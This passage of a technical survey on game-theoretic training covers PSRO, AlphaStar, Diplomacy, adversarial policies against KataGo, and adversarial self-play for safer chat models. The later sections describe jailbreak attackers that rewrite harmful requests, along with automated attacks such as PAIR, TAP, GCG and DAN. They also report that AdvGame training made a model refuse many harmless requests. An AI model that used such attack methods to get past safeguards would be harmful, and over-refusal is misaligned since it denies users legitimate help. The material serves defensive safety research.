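| Finding a path | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

All the pairs within a row have the same rules, map and learning method, so the loss comes entirely from the change of partner. The loss is larger on the bigger map, where the agents see a smaller share of what is going on. In the last two games there is almost no loss, presumably because the agents do not need to coordinate.

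Joint-policy correlation is a form of cross-play, so, as with the Hanabi agents, a good result does not guarantee good play with a different kind of partner. Each score is the sum of both agents' points, so it does not show which agent played worse.

### Policy-space response oracles

The remedy is an algorithm called policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. An "oracle" here is a procedure that finds a best response, at least approximately. The algorithm works as follows:

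1. Give each player a set containing one policy, such as playing at random.
2. Let the policies play one another and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. Use the table to compute a mixture for each player, meaning a probability for each policy in the set.
4. For each player, train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from the others' mixtures.
5. Add the new policies to the sets and return to step 2.

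The opponents in step 4 are frozen, so ordinary single-agent methods apply. The learner also plays against many opponents, which makes it harder to rely on the habits of any one of them.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how the sets grow. Suppose both players start with only Rock, and step 3 uses an equilibrium of the table. In the first round, the best response to Rock is Paper, so both players add Paper. In the game restricted to Rock and Paper, Paper wins or ties every time, so the equilibrium puts all the weight on Paper. In the second round, the best response to Paper is Scissors, so both players add Scissors. With all three actions in the table, the equilibrium gives each a probability of 1/3. No new policy can earn more than zero against this equilibrium, so the algorithm stops.

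The rule for choosing the mixture determines what happens after Paper. Several older methods are special cases of PSRO that differ only in this rule:

| Method | Weights on the set | 1st addition | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated best response | All on the latest policy | Paper | Scissors | Rock |
| Fictitious play | Equal weight on every addition so far | Paper | Paper | Paper (tied with Scissors) |
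| Double oracle | Equilibrium of the table | Paper | Scissors | None needed |

Iterated best response cycles forever. Fictitious play approaches the equilibrium slowly because it can change the mixture only by adding the same responses again. Double oracle, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues proposed in 2003, computes the equilibrium weights directly from the payoff table. Independent learning also fits the scheme, with all the weight on an opponent that is still learning.

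Double oracle can still be slow. Researchers often measure distance from equilibrium with NashConv, the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response. In two-player zero-sum games, they also call it exploitability. In the example, NashConv starts at 2, is still 2 after the first round and falls to 0 after the second. It doesn't fall until every action is in the set, so a large game with the same structure could need thousands of additions. But Lanctot and colleagues point to evidence that equilibria in many games use only a small share of the available strategies.

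An equilibrium mixture can also leave some opponents out of training. After the first round above, the mixture gives Rock no weight, so the next policy never practises against it and learns to play Scissors, which loses to Rock. Lanctot and colleagues therefore give every policy in the set a minimum probability.

### What the mixtures achieved

The payoff table grows quickly with the number of players. Ten policies for each of seven players give ten million combinations. Lanctot and colleagues used an approximation in their grid-world experiments. It trains a fixed number of levels in parallel, each against the levels below it, and estimates the mixtures without storing the table.

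With ten levels, the loss in laser tag fell from 34.2% to 5.5% on the smallest map and from 71.7% to 15.0% on the largest. On the largest map, the agents scored slightly less than independent learners when playing with their own training partners (18.72 versus 20.15), but much more with partners from other runs (15.90 versus 5.71). Five levels did almost as well as ten on that map. Using only the top-level policy instead of the whole mixture raised the loss to 14.7% on the smallest map but lowered it to 11.8% on the largest, so there is conflicting evidence on whether agents need the mixture after training.

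In Leduc poker, a simplified game with six cards and two rounds of betting, Lanctot and colleagues compared PSRO and its parallel version with neural fictitious self-play, a version of fictitious play that uses neural networks. Both forms of PSRO improved faster at first, but neural fictitious self-play ended with lower exploitability. The PSRO policies won more against fixed, weaker opponents. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that these policies had learned to recognise flaws in an opponent's play and adapt during the game, which may have left them further from equilibrium.

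### The StarCraft league

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained with a related method. StarCraft II is a strategy game in which two players build armies in real time and see only part of what the other is doing. AlphaStar first learned to imitate recorded human games, then improved by playing against a league of other agents.

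Plain self-play was not enough because strategies in StarCraft can beat one another in a cycle. An agent that trains only against its latest version gets no practice against strategies it has abandoned, so it can forget how to defend against them. An old strategy then becomes a good response again.

Fictitious self-play avoids this by giving all past versions equal weight, but it wastes many games on opponents the agent always beats. Vinyals and colleagues instead chose a past opponent B for an agent A with a probability proportional to

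(1 − probability that A beats B)ᵖ

where a larger p concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. Suppose A always beats 99 of its 100 past opponents and beats the last one only 10% of the time. Its average win rate is 99.1%, and under equal weights it would spend only one game in a hundred on its weakness. With the formula, it spends all of them on it.

The league had three kinds of agent:

- Main agents played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against past players chosen by the formula. The remaining 15% went to players they could no longer beat and to past exploiters.
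- Main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the main agents. After adding a copy to the league, they started again from the imitation of human play.
- League exploiters trained against all past players to find strategies that nobody in the league could beat. They started again a quarter of the time.

Twelve agents trained for 44 days and added almost 900 frozen players to the league. The main agents then played anonymously on the game's official online platform and ranked above 99.8% of active human players. The agents that had only imitated people ranked above 84%.

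Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the system separately in shorter runs, on one map with one of the game's three races. The Elo ratings in the table come from games against a fixed set of test agents. The last column gives the lowest win rate against any past version, averaged over training.

| Opponents in training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past players equally | 1,143 | 69% |
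| Harder past players more often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half harder past players | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play alone produced nearly the highest rating, so the rating was a poor measure of how much the agents had forgotten. Adding main exploiters to the last setting raised the rating to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The total gain of 284 points corresponds to winning about 84% of games against an agent trained without exploiters.

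Human data mattered even more. Without them, the rating in the same tests was 149, compared with 1,540 when the agents used them throughout training. The league was therefore good at improving and combining strategies that people had already found, but these tests do not show that it could have found them by itself. The online games do not settle how exploitable AlphaStar was either, because its opponents did not know whom they were playing and could not prepare. (Attacks on a finished agent belong with the fixed Go programs and chat models.)

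### Sampled best responses in Diplomacy

Unlike a two-player StarCraft match, Diplomacy has seven players, who compete for territory on a map of Europe and need one another's help to win. They all move simultaneously, and there can be between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ legal combinations of moves in a turn, so nobody can compute an exact best response. In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) used an approximation that requires little computation for the version of the game without negotiation.

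The sampled best response method looks only one turn ahead. It draws a limited number of candidate moves for the player from one policy and a limited number of combined moves for the six opponents from another. A neural network estimates the value of the position that results from each pairing, and the player chooses the candidate with the highest average value. The researchers generated games this way, trained a network to imitate the improved play, and repeated the process.

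Sampling also makes the responses less extreme. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays Rock 50%, Paper 30% and Scissors 20% of the time. The exact best response is always Paper, which loses every round to Scissors. A player who samples one opponent move and responds to it plays Paper 50%, Scissors 30% and Rock 20% of the time. An opponent can win at most an average of 0.3 per round against this mixture.

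Anthony and colleagues compared iterated best response with two forms of fictitious play. In the first, a single network learned the average of all past responses. In the second, the opponents used a randomly chosen past version of the network. All three methods started from a network that imitated human play. The table shows the average score of one agent against six copies of another. Identical agents would score 14.3%.

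| Single agent | Against six DipNet agents | Against six from iterated best response | Against six from the second form |
|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet, an earlier imitation of human play | 14.3% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Fictitious play, first form | 30.1% | 7.0% | 6.1% |
| Iterated best response | 23.3% | 13.6% | 12.6% |
| Fictitious play, second form | 20.4% | 15.3% | 13.5% |

The order of the three new methods reverses between the first column and the others. The agent that did best against imitations of human play did worst against trained opponents, so testing against a single population would be a poor guide to which method to use.

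Although iterated best response trained each version only to beat the one before, it did not cycle, and nearly every version beat all the earlier ones. Anthony and colleagues attribute this to the randomness of sampled responses. In Colonel Blotto, a simpler game in which they could compute exact best responses, the method worked poorly with exact responses and much better with sampled ones.

The agents improved steadily but remained exploitable. At the end of training, the strongest exploiter found won 48% of its games against six copies of an agent, more than three times an equal share of one in seven. This win rate had changed little during training, although exploiters that had only a few samples of an agent's play became less successful. The true exploitability could be higher, because the strongest exploiters also used sampled responses.

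### Why recorded play gives biased best responses

All these methods train each new policy in fresh games, which can be slow, expensive or dangerous outside a simulator. Offline reinforcement learning instead trains an agent on a fixed record of past play. In *Offline Fictitious Self-Play for Competitive Games*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) use rock-paper-scissors to show two ways this can go wrong.

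In the first example, the recorded games come from players who choose Rock 60% of the time and Paper and Scissors 20% each. A policy that copies these players loses an average of 0.4 per round to someone who always plays Paper. A best response to them can do even worse, because it always plays Paper and so loses every round to someone who always plays Scissors. The recorded games include every action, but the players in them never adapt to their opponents.

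In the second example, one player has an extra action, Rock2, that works exactly like Rock. The only recorded use of Rock2 is against Scissors, where it won. A learner that trusts the record concludes that Rock2 always wins and plays nothing else, so any opponent who plays Paper beats the learner every time. The learner would soon discover the mistake if it could play new games.

The same mistake is likely whenever an agent learns a best response from recorded play. A best response usually takes actions the recorded players rarely took, so it leads to situations with few or no examples. The learner's estimates are least reliable in those situations, and because it picks the action with the highest estimate, it tends to pick one whose value it overestimates.

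### Sharing one set of games between the players

In standard PSRO, each player trains its best response in separate games. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) instead has the players generate one set of games with their current mixtures and computes all the best responses from it. This halves the number of training games with two players and cuts it to one tenth with ten, but introduces the bias just described.

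Three corrections were tested. The first, a conservative one, lets a new policy depart from the current mixture only in situations with enough recorded examples. In the second, the agents explore while generating the games, either by playing random actions some of the time or by playing the best response they are currently learning. The third is a hybrid in which the players train in separate games every tenth or thirtieth round.

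In Kuhn poker, a tiny game in which the agents' ordinary play covers every situation, training on shared games without any correction worked almost as well as training on separate ones. The corrections mattered in Leduc poker, which has many more situations. Each method ran for 100 rounds, with up to 10,000 games per player for separate training and up to 10,000 in total for shared training.

| Method | Training games | Exploitability in Leduc poker |
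|---|---|---|
| Standard PSRO | 2 million | Lowest |
| Shared games, no correction | 1 million | Stops falling at a much higher level |
| Conservative | 1 million | Better, but still far from PSRO |
| Random actions 10% of the time | 1 million | Moderately better |
| New response 50% of the time | 1 million | Close to PSRO |
| The same, with separate training every tenth round | 1.1 million | Equal to PSRO |

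Playing the new response half the time worked best because it produces data in the situations that this response leads to. It also shows each player how the others are about to play, which Bighashdel and colleagues think explains why this method improved even faster than standard PSRO in the early rounds. Random actions are much less efficient, and at rates above 40% they gave worse results than no correction. The conservative method did poorly even though the researchers picked the best threshold for "enough examples" in every round, which someone using the method in practice could not do.

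The successful correction halves the number of games but weakens the theoretical guarantee. If a share δ of play is exploration, the players learn to respond to opponents slightly different from those in the mixture. Bighashdel and colleagues give a proof that in two-player zero-sum games the final mixture is within ε + 2Rδ of equilibrium, where ε is the error in the best responses and R is the range of possible payoffs. At the recommended δ of 0.5, this bound is at least R, so it guarantees nothing. The proof also treats the change in a single decision as the change over the whole game, although such changes compound over several decisions. The evidence for this method therefore comes from the experiments, which used three random seeds.

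The results were similar in three games with continuous movement, where agents chase, deceive or push one another. The version with targeted exploration matched standard PSRO, and both were less exploitable than agents trained by two common methods without a growing set of opponents. The researchers had to estimate exploitability by training three opponents and using the most successful one, so a better opponent might have found more weaknesses. All versions of PSRO still had to play many more games than the common methods.

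### When nobody can play new games

Targeted exploration works by changing which games the agents play, so it cannot help when the record of games is fixed. Offline fictitious self-play, the method of Chen and colleagues, instead changes how much each recorded game counts. If the recorded opponent plays an action with probability σ and the opponent of interest would play it with probability σ′, the example gets a weight of σ′/σ, the same ratio used earlier to describe how other agents affect the data.

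In the first rock-paper-scissors example, the recorded opponent plays Rock 60% of the time. The learner can imitate an opponent who plays each action a third of the time by giving rounds with Rock a weight of 0.56 and the others 1.67. It can then compute a best response to this opponent without playing against it, and repeat the process as in fictitious play. The weights for each move multiply over a longer game, so ten moves with a weight of 2 each give a single example a weight of 1,024, which makes learning unstable. To reduce the problem, Chen and colleagues use the weights to decide how often the learner sees each example, instead of using them to scale its updates.

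Weights cannot supply examples of an action that nobody recorded, so the method also uses conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare or missing in the record. With this correction, the learner in the second example avoids relying on Rock2.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on Leduc poker, the board game Oshi-Zumo and a larger version of Kuhn poker, using records of 10,000 games from players of different strengths. Its policies were usually less exploitable than those produced by imitating the recorded players or by an earlier method for finding equilibria from records. When the recorded players were experts, it did about as well as imitation. Both parts of the method were necessary. Without a correction for rare actions, fictitious self-play settled on highly exploitable policies in Leduc poker. The three corrections tested worked about equally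 well.

The method needs no new games, but computing the weights roughly doubles the training time. It also cannot make up for everything missing from the recorded games. In *Offline Fictitious Self-Play for Competitive Games* (2024), an earlier version of the study, even an equilibrium of the recorded part of Leduc poker was highly exploitable in the full game.

Chen and colleagues also trained a robot arm to stop people from throwing a ball into one of three baskets. The recorded data contained only 200 throws, 150 of them with the robot moving at random. They then tested each method on 20 throws at each basket.

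| Method | Basket 1 | Basket 2 | Basket 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 55% | 35% | 40% | 43% |
| Imitation of successful defences | 45% | 50% | 65% | 53% |
| Conservative Q-learning alone | 40% | 85% | 80% | 68% |
| Offline fictitious self-play | 80% | 75% | 90% | 82% |

Of the recorded throws, 28% missed all the baskets and only 11% went to the middle one. The simulated thrower the robot trained against missed 4% of the time and chose the middle basket twice as often, so it was a better opponent than the one in the robot's data. With only 60 throws per method, the difference between the last two averages could be due to chance. The gap at the first basket, 16 successful defences against 8, is stronger evidence that conservative Q-learning alone had left a weakness. But the human throwers had not trained against this robot, so the win rates do not measure how well a person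 could do after practising against it.

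## Fixed Go programs and chat models facing opponents that train against them

An opponent that trains against a finished program learns an approximate best response to a fixed strategy, and its win rate is a lower bound on how exploitable that strategy is. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained such opponents against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go-playing program. Deployed chat models face a similar problem because users can keep trying new requests on a model that does not change.

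### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of opposing stones by surrounding them completely. The program KataGo learned the game by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program then searches ahead from the current position. More search makes it stronger, and the amount of search is usually measured in visits, or search steps, per move.

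Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. Anyone with a copy of a program has at least this much access. The new opponent started with a random network and learned only from its own moves in games against a frozen KataGo. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. At first it would have lost every game against the full program, so it started against early versions of KataGo without search and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

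Training the first opponent took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. When KataGo played without search, the opponent won 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. After the researchers added a rule to KataGo against early passing, this opponent lost all 1,000 games.

A second opponent, trained against the protected version with 14% of KataGo's compute, found a different weakness. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' project page, describes how the opponent lets KataGo surround a small group of its stones, then surrounds the ring of stones KataGo has formed. KataGo does not defend the ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before it loses the ring.

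| KataGo's search | Games | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, with the passing rule | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits, with the passing rule | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. More search helps but is not a practical defence, because ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

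With the same strategy, the opponent also won some games against two other superhuman programs it had never played, 6.1% against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, even though it was still predicting KataGo's replies. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

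The trained opponent beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats, so the three form a cycle as in rock-paper-scissors. KataGo's results against ordinary players therefore did not reveal its weakness against this opponent. Researchers had previously argued that such cycles become rarer in games like Go as the players get stronger.

### Why self-play left these positions out

In self-play, the other player's policy σ is the same as the learner's policy π, so a position appears in the training data only if KataGo itself plays towards it. If a ring attack takes ten particular moves and KataGo would choose each one 1% of the time, only one game in 10²⁰ would contain all ten. Held-out self-play games would lack these positions too.

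If a ring did appear in self-play, KataGo would probably learn little from it. The same network plays both sides, so if it wrongly treats the ring as safe, neither side tries to capture or defend it. The ring then survives, and the result of the game reinforces the mistake.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues also consider self-play a likely cause. They suggest that playing an opponent with identical strength and reasoning discourages exploration, so a program can settle on a way of judging groups that fails badly on rings. They reached this view partly by testing another possible cause, the network's design.

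### Three defences and what happened after retraining

From December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, started about 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original opponent lost all 50 games against a version of KataGo using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then retrained the opponent against the new versions, using about half the compute of its first training. The retrained opponent won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 17.5% when it used 100,000.

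Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo, which had more than twice as much of this training, and two other defences. In one of these other defences, a copy of KataGo and an opponent took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In each round, the copy played 18% of its games against the latest opponent and the rest against itself.

The third defence was to use a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might misjudge a large ring, while a vision transformer can relate distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer through self-play, and it won two of three games against professionals.

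The table shows how opponents did after training against the finished defences.

| Program | Opponent | Visits | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring attack, retrained again | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Opponent from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
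| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained opponent | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | The same opponent | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences worked well against the attacks they were trained on. The December 2023 version never lost to the original opponent. In the nine-round training, each new version, playing at 256 visits, soon won more than 95% of its games against its training opponent. Then a new or retrained opponent found another way to win, usually with a ring of a slightly different shape. The differences are subtle to a human player, who can defend against each shape equally easily.

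The new attack in the second row, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, took only 6% of that program's training compute. The separately trained opponent in the fifth row took less than 5%, but it mostly failed when the program searched more. The opponent from the last round took 26% and still won often when the program searched extensively.

The vision transformer also lost, so convolution is not the cause. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* had already reported that convolutional networks with larger neighbourhoods did not help, although those networks had learned from old KataGo games. Tseng and colleagues did not train a Go program without self-play, so the role of self-play remains a hypothesis. Missing data cannot be the whole explanation, because the later versions of KataGo trained on many ring positions and still misjudged new variants. The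 network therefore also generalises poorly from the examples it has.

Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might still make a program safe. The main obstacle is the compute needed to find the attacks, which was 18 times the compute needed to defend against them in the nine-round training. They also suggest training against many opponents, as the StarCraft league did, or updating the program while opponents are learning to beat it. No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to show a Go program that withstands a freshly trained opponent, and it is unclear how KataGo's more recent versions would do.

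*Position* (2025), a paper on the security of machine-learning models, describes a similar history in image recognition. Each defence countered known attacks, and researchers then found new ones that evaded it.

### Safety training and users who adapt

Developers often use a fixed set of examples to train chat models to handle harmful requests safely. Good results on such a set carry over to real use only if users make similar requests. In the talk *LLM Safety is a Multi-agent Problem*, Jaques objects that this approach treats the user as a static environment, when users are "dynamic, non-stationary, best-responding agents".

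Suppose a harmful request can take many forms, and a model gives an unsafe answer to 10% of them. A test that picks forms at random will measure a failure rate of 10%. But a user who keeps trying random forms has a 90% chance of finding one that works within 22 attempts. If the user then sends only that form, the failure rate rises to 100%, even though the model hasn't changed.

If the developers add that form of attack to the training data, the user's best response is to look for another. Each fix addresses the previous round of attacks and prompts new ones, so the shift away from the training data is endogenous, as it is when loan applicants respond to a new scoring rule.

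### Training an attacker and a defender together

One alternative is to let the attacks change during training. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, a paper co-authored by Jaques, propose a method called Self-RedTeam. A single language model plays both sides:

1. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it so that the defender is more likely to respond wrongly.
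2. The defender sees only the rewritten request and answers it. Both players can reason in private text that the other does not see.
3. A separate model, the judge, decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the shared model from the rewards of both roles.

Let h be the reward for a harmless answer and r the reward for correctly deciding whether to refuse. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, so this part of the game is zero-sum.

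| Request | Defender's response | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | h + r | −h − r |
| Harmful | Gives a harmless answer without refusing | h − r | r − h |
| Harmful | Gives a harmful answer | −h − r | h + r |
| Harmless | Gives a harmless answer | h + r | −h − r |
| Harmless | Refuses | h − r | r − h |

The harmless requests are there because a defender that saw only harmful ones could win by refusing everything. Two further rewards are outside the zero-sum part, one for keeping to the required format and one for an attacker that does not change whether a request is harmful.

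### Gains over a fixed opponent

Liu and colleagues compared this method with reinforcement learning on a fixed set of attacks. The table gives results for Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The first three columns of results show how often harmful requests from three benchmarks led to harmful answers, and the last shows the win rate against OpenAI's GPT-4o on ordinary instructions.

| Training | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless requests answered | Win rate |
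|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 16.9% | 74.2% | 21.7% | 95.6% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 9.4% | 51.4% | 12.2% | 96.8% | 22.5% |
| Joint training | 5.4% | 27.2% | 4.0% | 97.1% | 21.0% |
| Fixed attacks and ordinary examples | 12.2% | 50.5% | 10.4% | 96.9% | 35.5% |
| Joint training and ordinary examples | 8.0% | 37.2% | 10.6% | 96.3% | 38.1% |

Joint training made the model safer than training on fixed attacks did in most of these comparisons, but it made ordinary answers much worse. Adding examples of good ordinary answers solved that problem but reduced the safety gain, and the advantage disappeared on the DAN benchmark. Joint training took 44 to 48% longer than training on fixed attacks when neither used the ordinary examples.

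An attacker also learns a wider range of tactics when its opponent changes. The attacker used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks against a fixed defender, but no tactic accounted for more than 30% when the two trained together. This is expected if the attacker learns a best response, because one action is enough to exploit a fixed opponent, as Paper is against someone who always plays Rock.

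The jointly trained model was also safer against three automated methods that adapt their attacks to its answers. The success rate of the most effective method, which spreads an attack over several turns of conversation, fell only from 76% to 66%. The success rates of the other two fell from 21.8% to 10.8% and from 17.0% to 10.5%.

### Two models with different goals

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, criticise Self-RedTeam for using one model as both attacker and defender, and for its zero-sum reward. They argue that a model able to write harmful attacks will necessarily be unsafe as a defender, so their method, AdvGame, uses two separate models. Under a zero-sum reward, an attacker can succeed just by making the defender produce gibberish. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender treats a harmful request as harmless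 or a harmless one as harmful. The judge picks the better of two answers, because language models compare answers more reliably than they score them.

Paulus and colleagues tested both methods on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. PAIR, TAP and GCG are automated attacks that adapt to the model they target.

| Attack | No extra training | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
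| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| AdvGame's own attacker | 55.6% | 40.9% | 11.3% |

When Paulus and colleagues tested Self-RedTeam, it reduced the success of PAIR by only 17%, compared with 39% when Liu and colleagues tested a model of the same size. The two groups used different test set-ups, and Paulus and colleagues were comparing Self-RedTeam with their own method. AdvGame did no better than Self-RedTeam against GCG, whose attacks need not be readable text, but its developers had targeted only natural-language attacks. The method can also make a model too cautious. A Llama model answered 98.8% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests before the training and 69.9% afterwards.

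They also changed one part of AdvGame at a time and measured how often attacks from three fixed benchmarks succeeded.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker does not learn to attack better | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores each answer separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| Latest models generate the training data | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

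An attacker that learns helps, but less than the other two features. In the full method, a moving average of recent models generates the training data, so neither player has to respond only to the other's latest version. Paulus and colleagues think this prevents overfitting to recent changes. Averaging and smaller steps also steadied Cournot's firms. However, the last row does not show whether the models were cycling.

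None of the attacks on AdvGame came from an attacker model newly trained against the finished defender. Attackers trained that way overcame the Go defences, so AdvGame's results are encouraging but do not show that it would withstand such an attacker.

Defences can also resist adaptive attacks without joint training. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) covers attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent reads. Its defence cut the average success rate of six adaptive attacks from about 32% to 2.9% on one model and from about 14% to 3.75% on another. The most successful attack still worked 7.5% of the time on the first model and 5% on the second.

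### The guarantee at equilibrium

In her talk, Jaques describes a procedure of this kind that can produce a "provably safe LLM". Liu and colleagues prove a narrower claim, that if the attacker and defender reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender's answer to every request is safe according to the judge. The theorem uses a simplified reward of −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a refusal, and at least 0 for any other safe answer.

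Suppose that in equilibrium the defender gives an unsafe answer to some request. The attacker could then send that request every time and hold the defender's payoff to −1. The attacker has no better option than its equilibrium strategy, so the defender must already be getting −1. But the defender could get 0 by refusing everything, so its strategy is not a best response and this cannot be an equilibrium.

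The proof does not show that training reaches an equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues describe the theorem as "not a guarantee of convergence". Robinson's theorem would not guarantee convergence here either, because it concerns average play under exact best responses, whereas Self-RedTeam adjusts one network in small steps and uses the latest version.

Nearly 100% of the defender's answers in training were harmless by the end, which Liu and colleagues cite as evidence that training gets close enough. But this measures safety only against the current attacker. KataGo also beat its latest training opponent in nearly every game of the nine-round experiment, and then lost to new opponents. Because some attacks on the trained chat models succeed, the guarantee does not yet apply to those models. Some of these attacks also fall outside the game, which covers only one request and one answer, not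 longer conversations.

The proof has another gap, because it assumes the answer to each request is fixed, while a chat model's answers are usually partly random. Suppose the best reply to request A is a refusal, worth 0, and request B has a helpful safe reply worth 1. The attacker always sends A and the defender always refuses. If B did arrive, the defender would give the helpful reply half the time and an unsafe one, worth −1, the other half. B would then be worth 0 on average, so the attacker gains nothing by switching to it. The defender gains nothing by improving its reply to B, because B never arrives. This is a Nash equilibrium, but an ordinary user who isn't trying to beat the model might still send B, and would get an unsafe reply half the time.

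AdvGame avoids this problem by penalising both models for moving away from their original behaviour. Every request therefore remains possible, so the defender gains by improving its answer to each one. Paulus and colleagues show that the game has a unique equilibrium if a model can adjust its answer to each request separately, which a real network cannot do exactly. The penalty also keeps unsafe answers possible, and how likely they are depends on the judge.

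Suppose there are only two possible answers to a request, one safe and one unsafe. If the judge prefers the safe one with probability P, then in equilibrium

odds of a safe answer = original odds × [ P / (1 − P) ]^(1/β)

where β is the weight of the penalty, 0.1 in the experiments. The table assumes that the original model gives each answer half the time.

| How often the judge prefers the safe answer | Unsafe answers in equilibrium |
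|---|---|
| 90% | Fewer than one in a billion |
| 60% | 1.7% |
| 55% | 12% |
| 45% | 88% |

Training makes the model almost perfectly safe on requests the judge usually gets right, but worse than before on requests where the judge slightly favors the wrong verdict. A better attacker does not correct this, because it learns from the same judge.

How much this matters in practice depends on how often judges are wrong about the requests people make. Liu and colleagues found that their models' safety also improved according to judges not used in training. A model trained with a newer judge did better on 8 of 11 safety measures than the one trained with the original judge. These results are good evidence that the models were not just exploiting one judge's mistakes, but the judges may share mistakes that neither the training nor these tests would detect.

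## The proposal to test AI systems against agents that adapt

The Go and chat-model experiments let an opponent learn against a finished system. Trivedi and colleagues argue in a position paper that this should become a normal way to evaluate any AI system that will work among people, organisations and other programs. The paper contains definitions, a short proof and a survey of examples, but no experiments.

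They object to what they call the solipsistic approach to AI development, which assumes that the outside world does not respond to the system. Besides exogeneity and stationarity, the approach assumes singleton framing, which treats other agents only as patterns for the system to predict. Developers train a language model on a fixed collection of text, adjust it using a frozen reward model (a program that scores its answers), and compare it with other models on fixed benchmarks. The text, reward model and benchmarks do not change in response to the model's improvement.

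After an AI system is deployed, people change their habits, organisations change their rules and other programs retrain. In a hypothetical example, three restaurant-booking systems make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users, and the restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Each system does what it was designed to do, but fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables.

### The train-test-deploy gap

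Let J_train(π) be the total reward that a policy π would earn if the world kept behaving as it did in the historical data, and J_deploy(π) what it earns once others have responded to it. The train-test-deploy gap is the difference:

Gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_deploy(π)

Held-back data cannot reveal this gap.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) gives a broader account of distributional shift. It names the actions and adaptations of other agents as a key source of shift, and adds that the variety of their behaviour makes it hard for a learner to generalise. On this account, a system can fail with unfamiliar partners even if they have not adapted to it. The report describes shift as more worrying when the agents' interests partly conflict. Such agents have to agree on a convention, as partners with the same goals do, but they also have to judge what the others would accept.

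### A pattern that wears out with use

A policy is self-undermining if the change that most improves its training performance makes its deployed performance worse. In symbols, the two gradients point in conflicting directions:

∇J_train · ∇J_deploy < 0

Suppose a fund trades on a pattern in share prices, and x is how hard it exploits the pattern. Each unit of x earns 10 − r, where r depends on how strongly other traders respond, so the fund's payoff is 10x − xr. In the historical data nobody was responding, so r = 0. Once the fund starts trading, the others respond with r = 5x, and the payoff becomes 10x − 5x².

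| x | Response r | Payoff according to the training data | Deployed payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 7.5 | 15 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 15 | 30 | −15 |

Based on the training data, a larger x is always better, but the deployed payoff peaks at x = 1 and falls back to zero at x = 2. There is a gap at every level of x, but the self-undermining property holds only when x is above 1.

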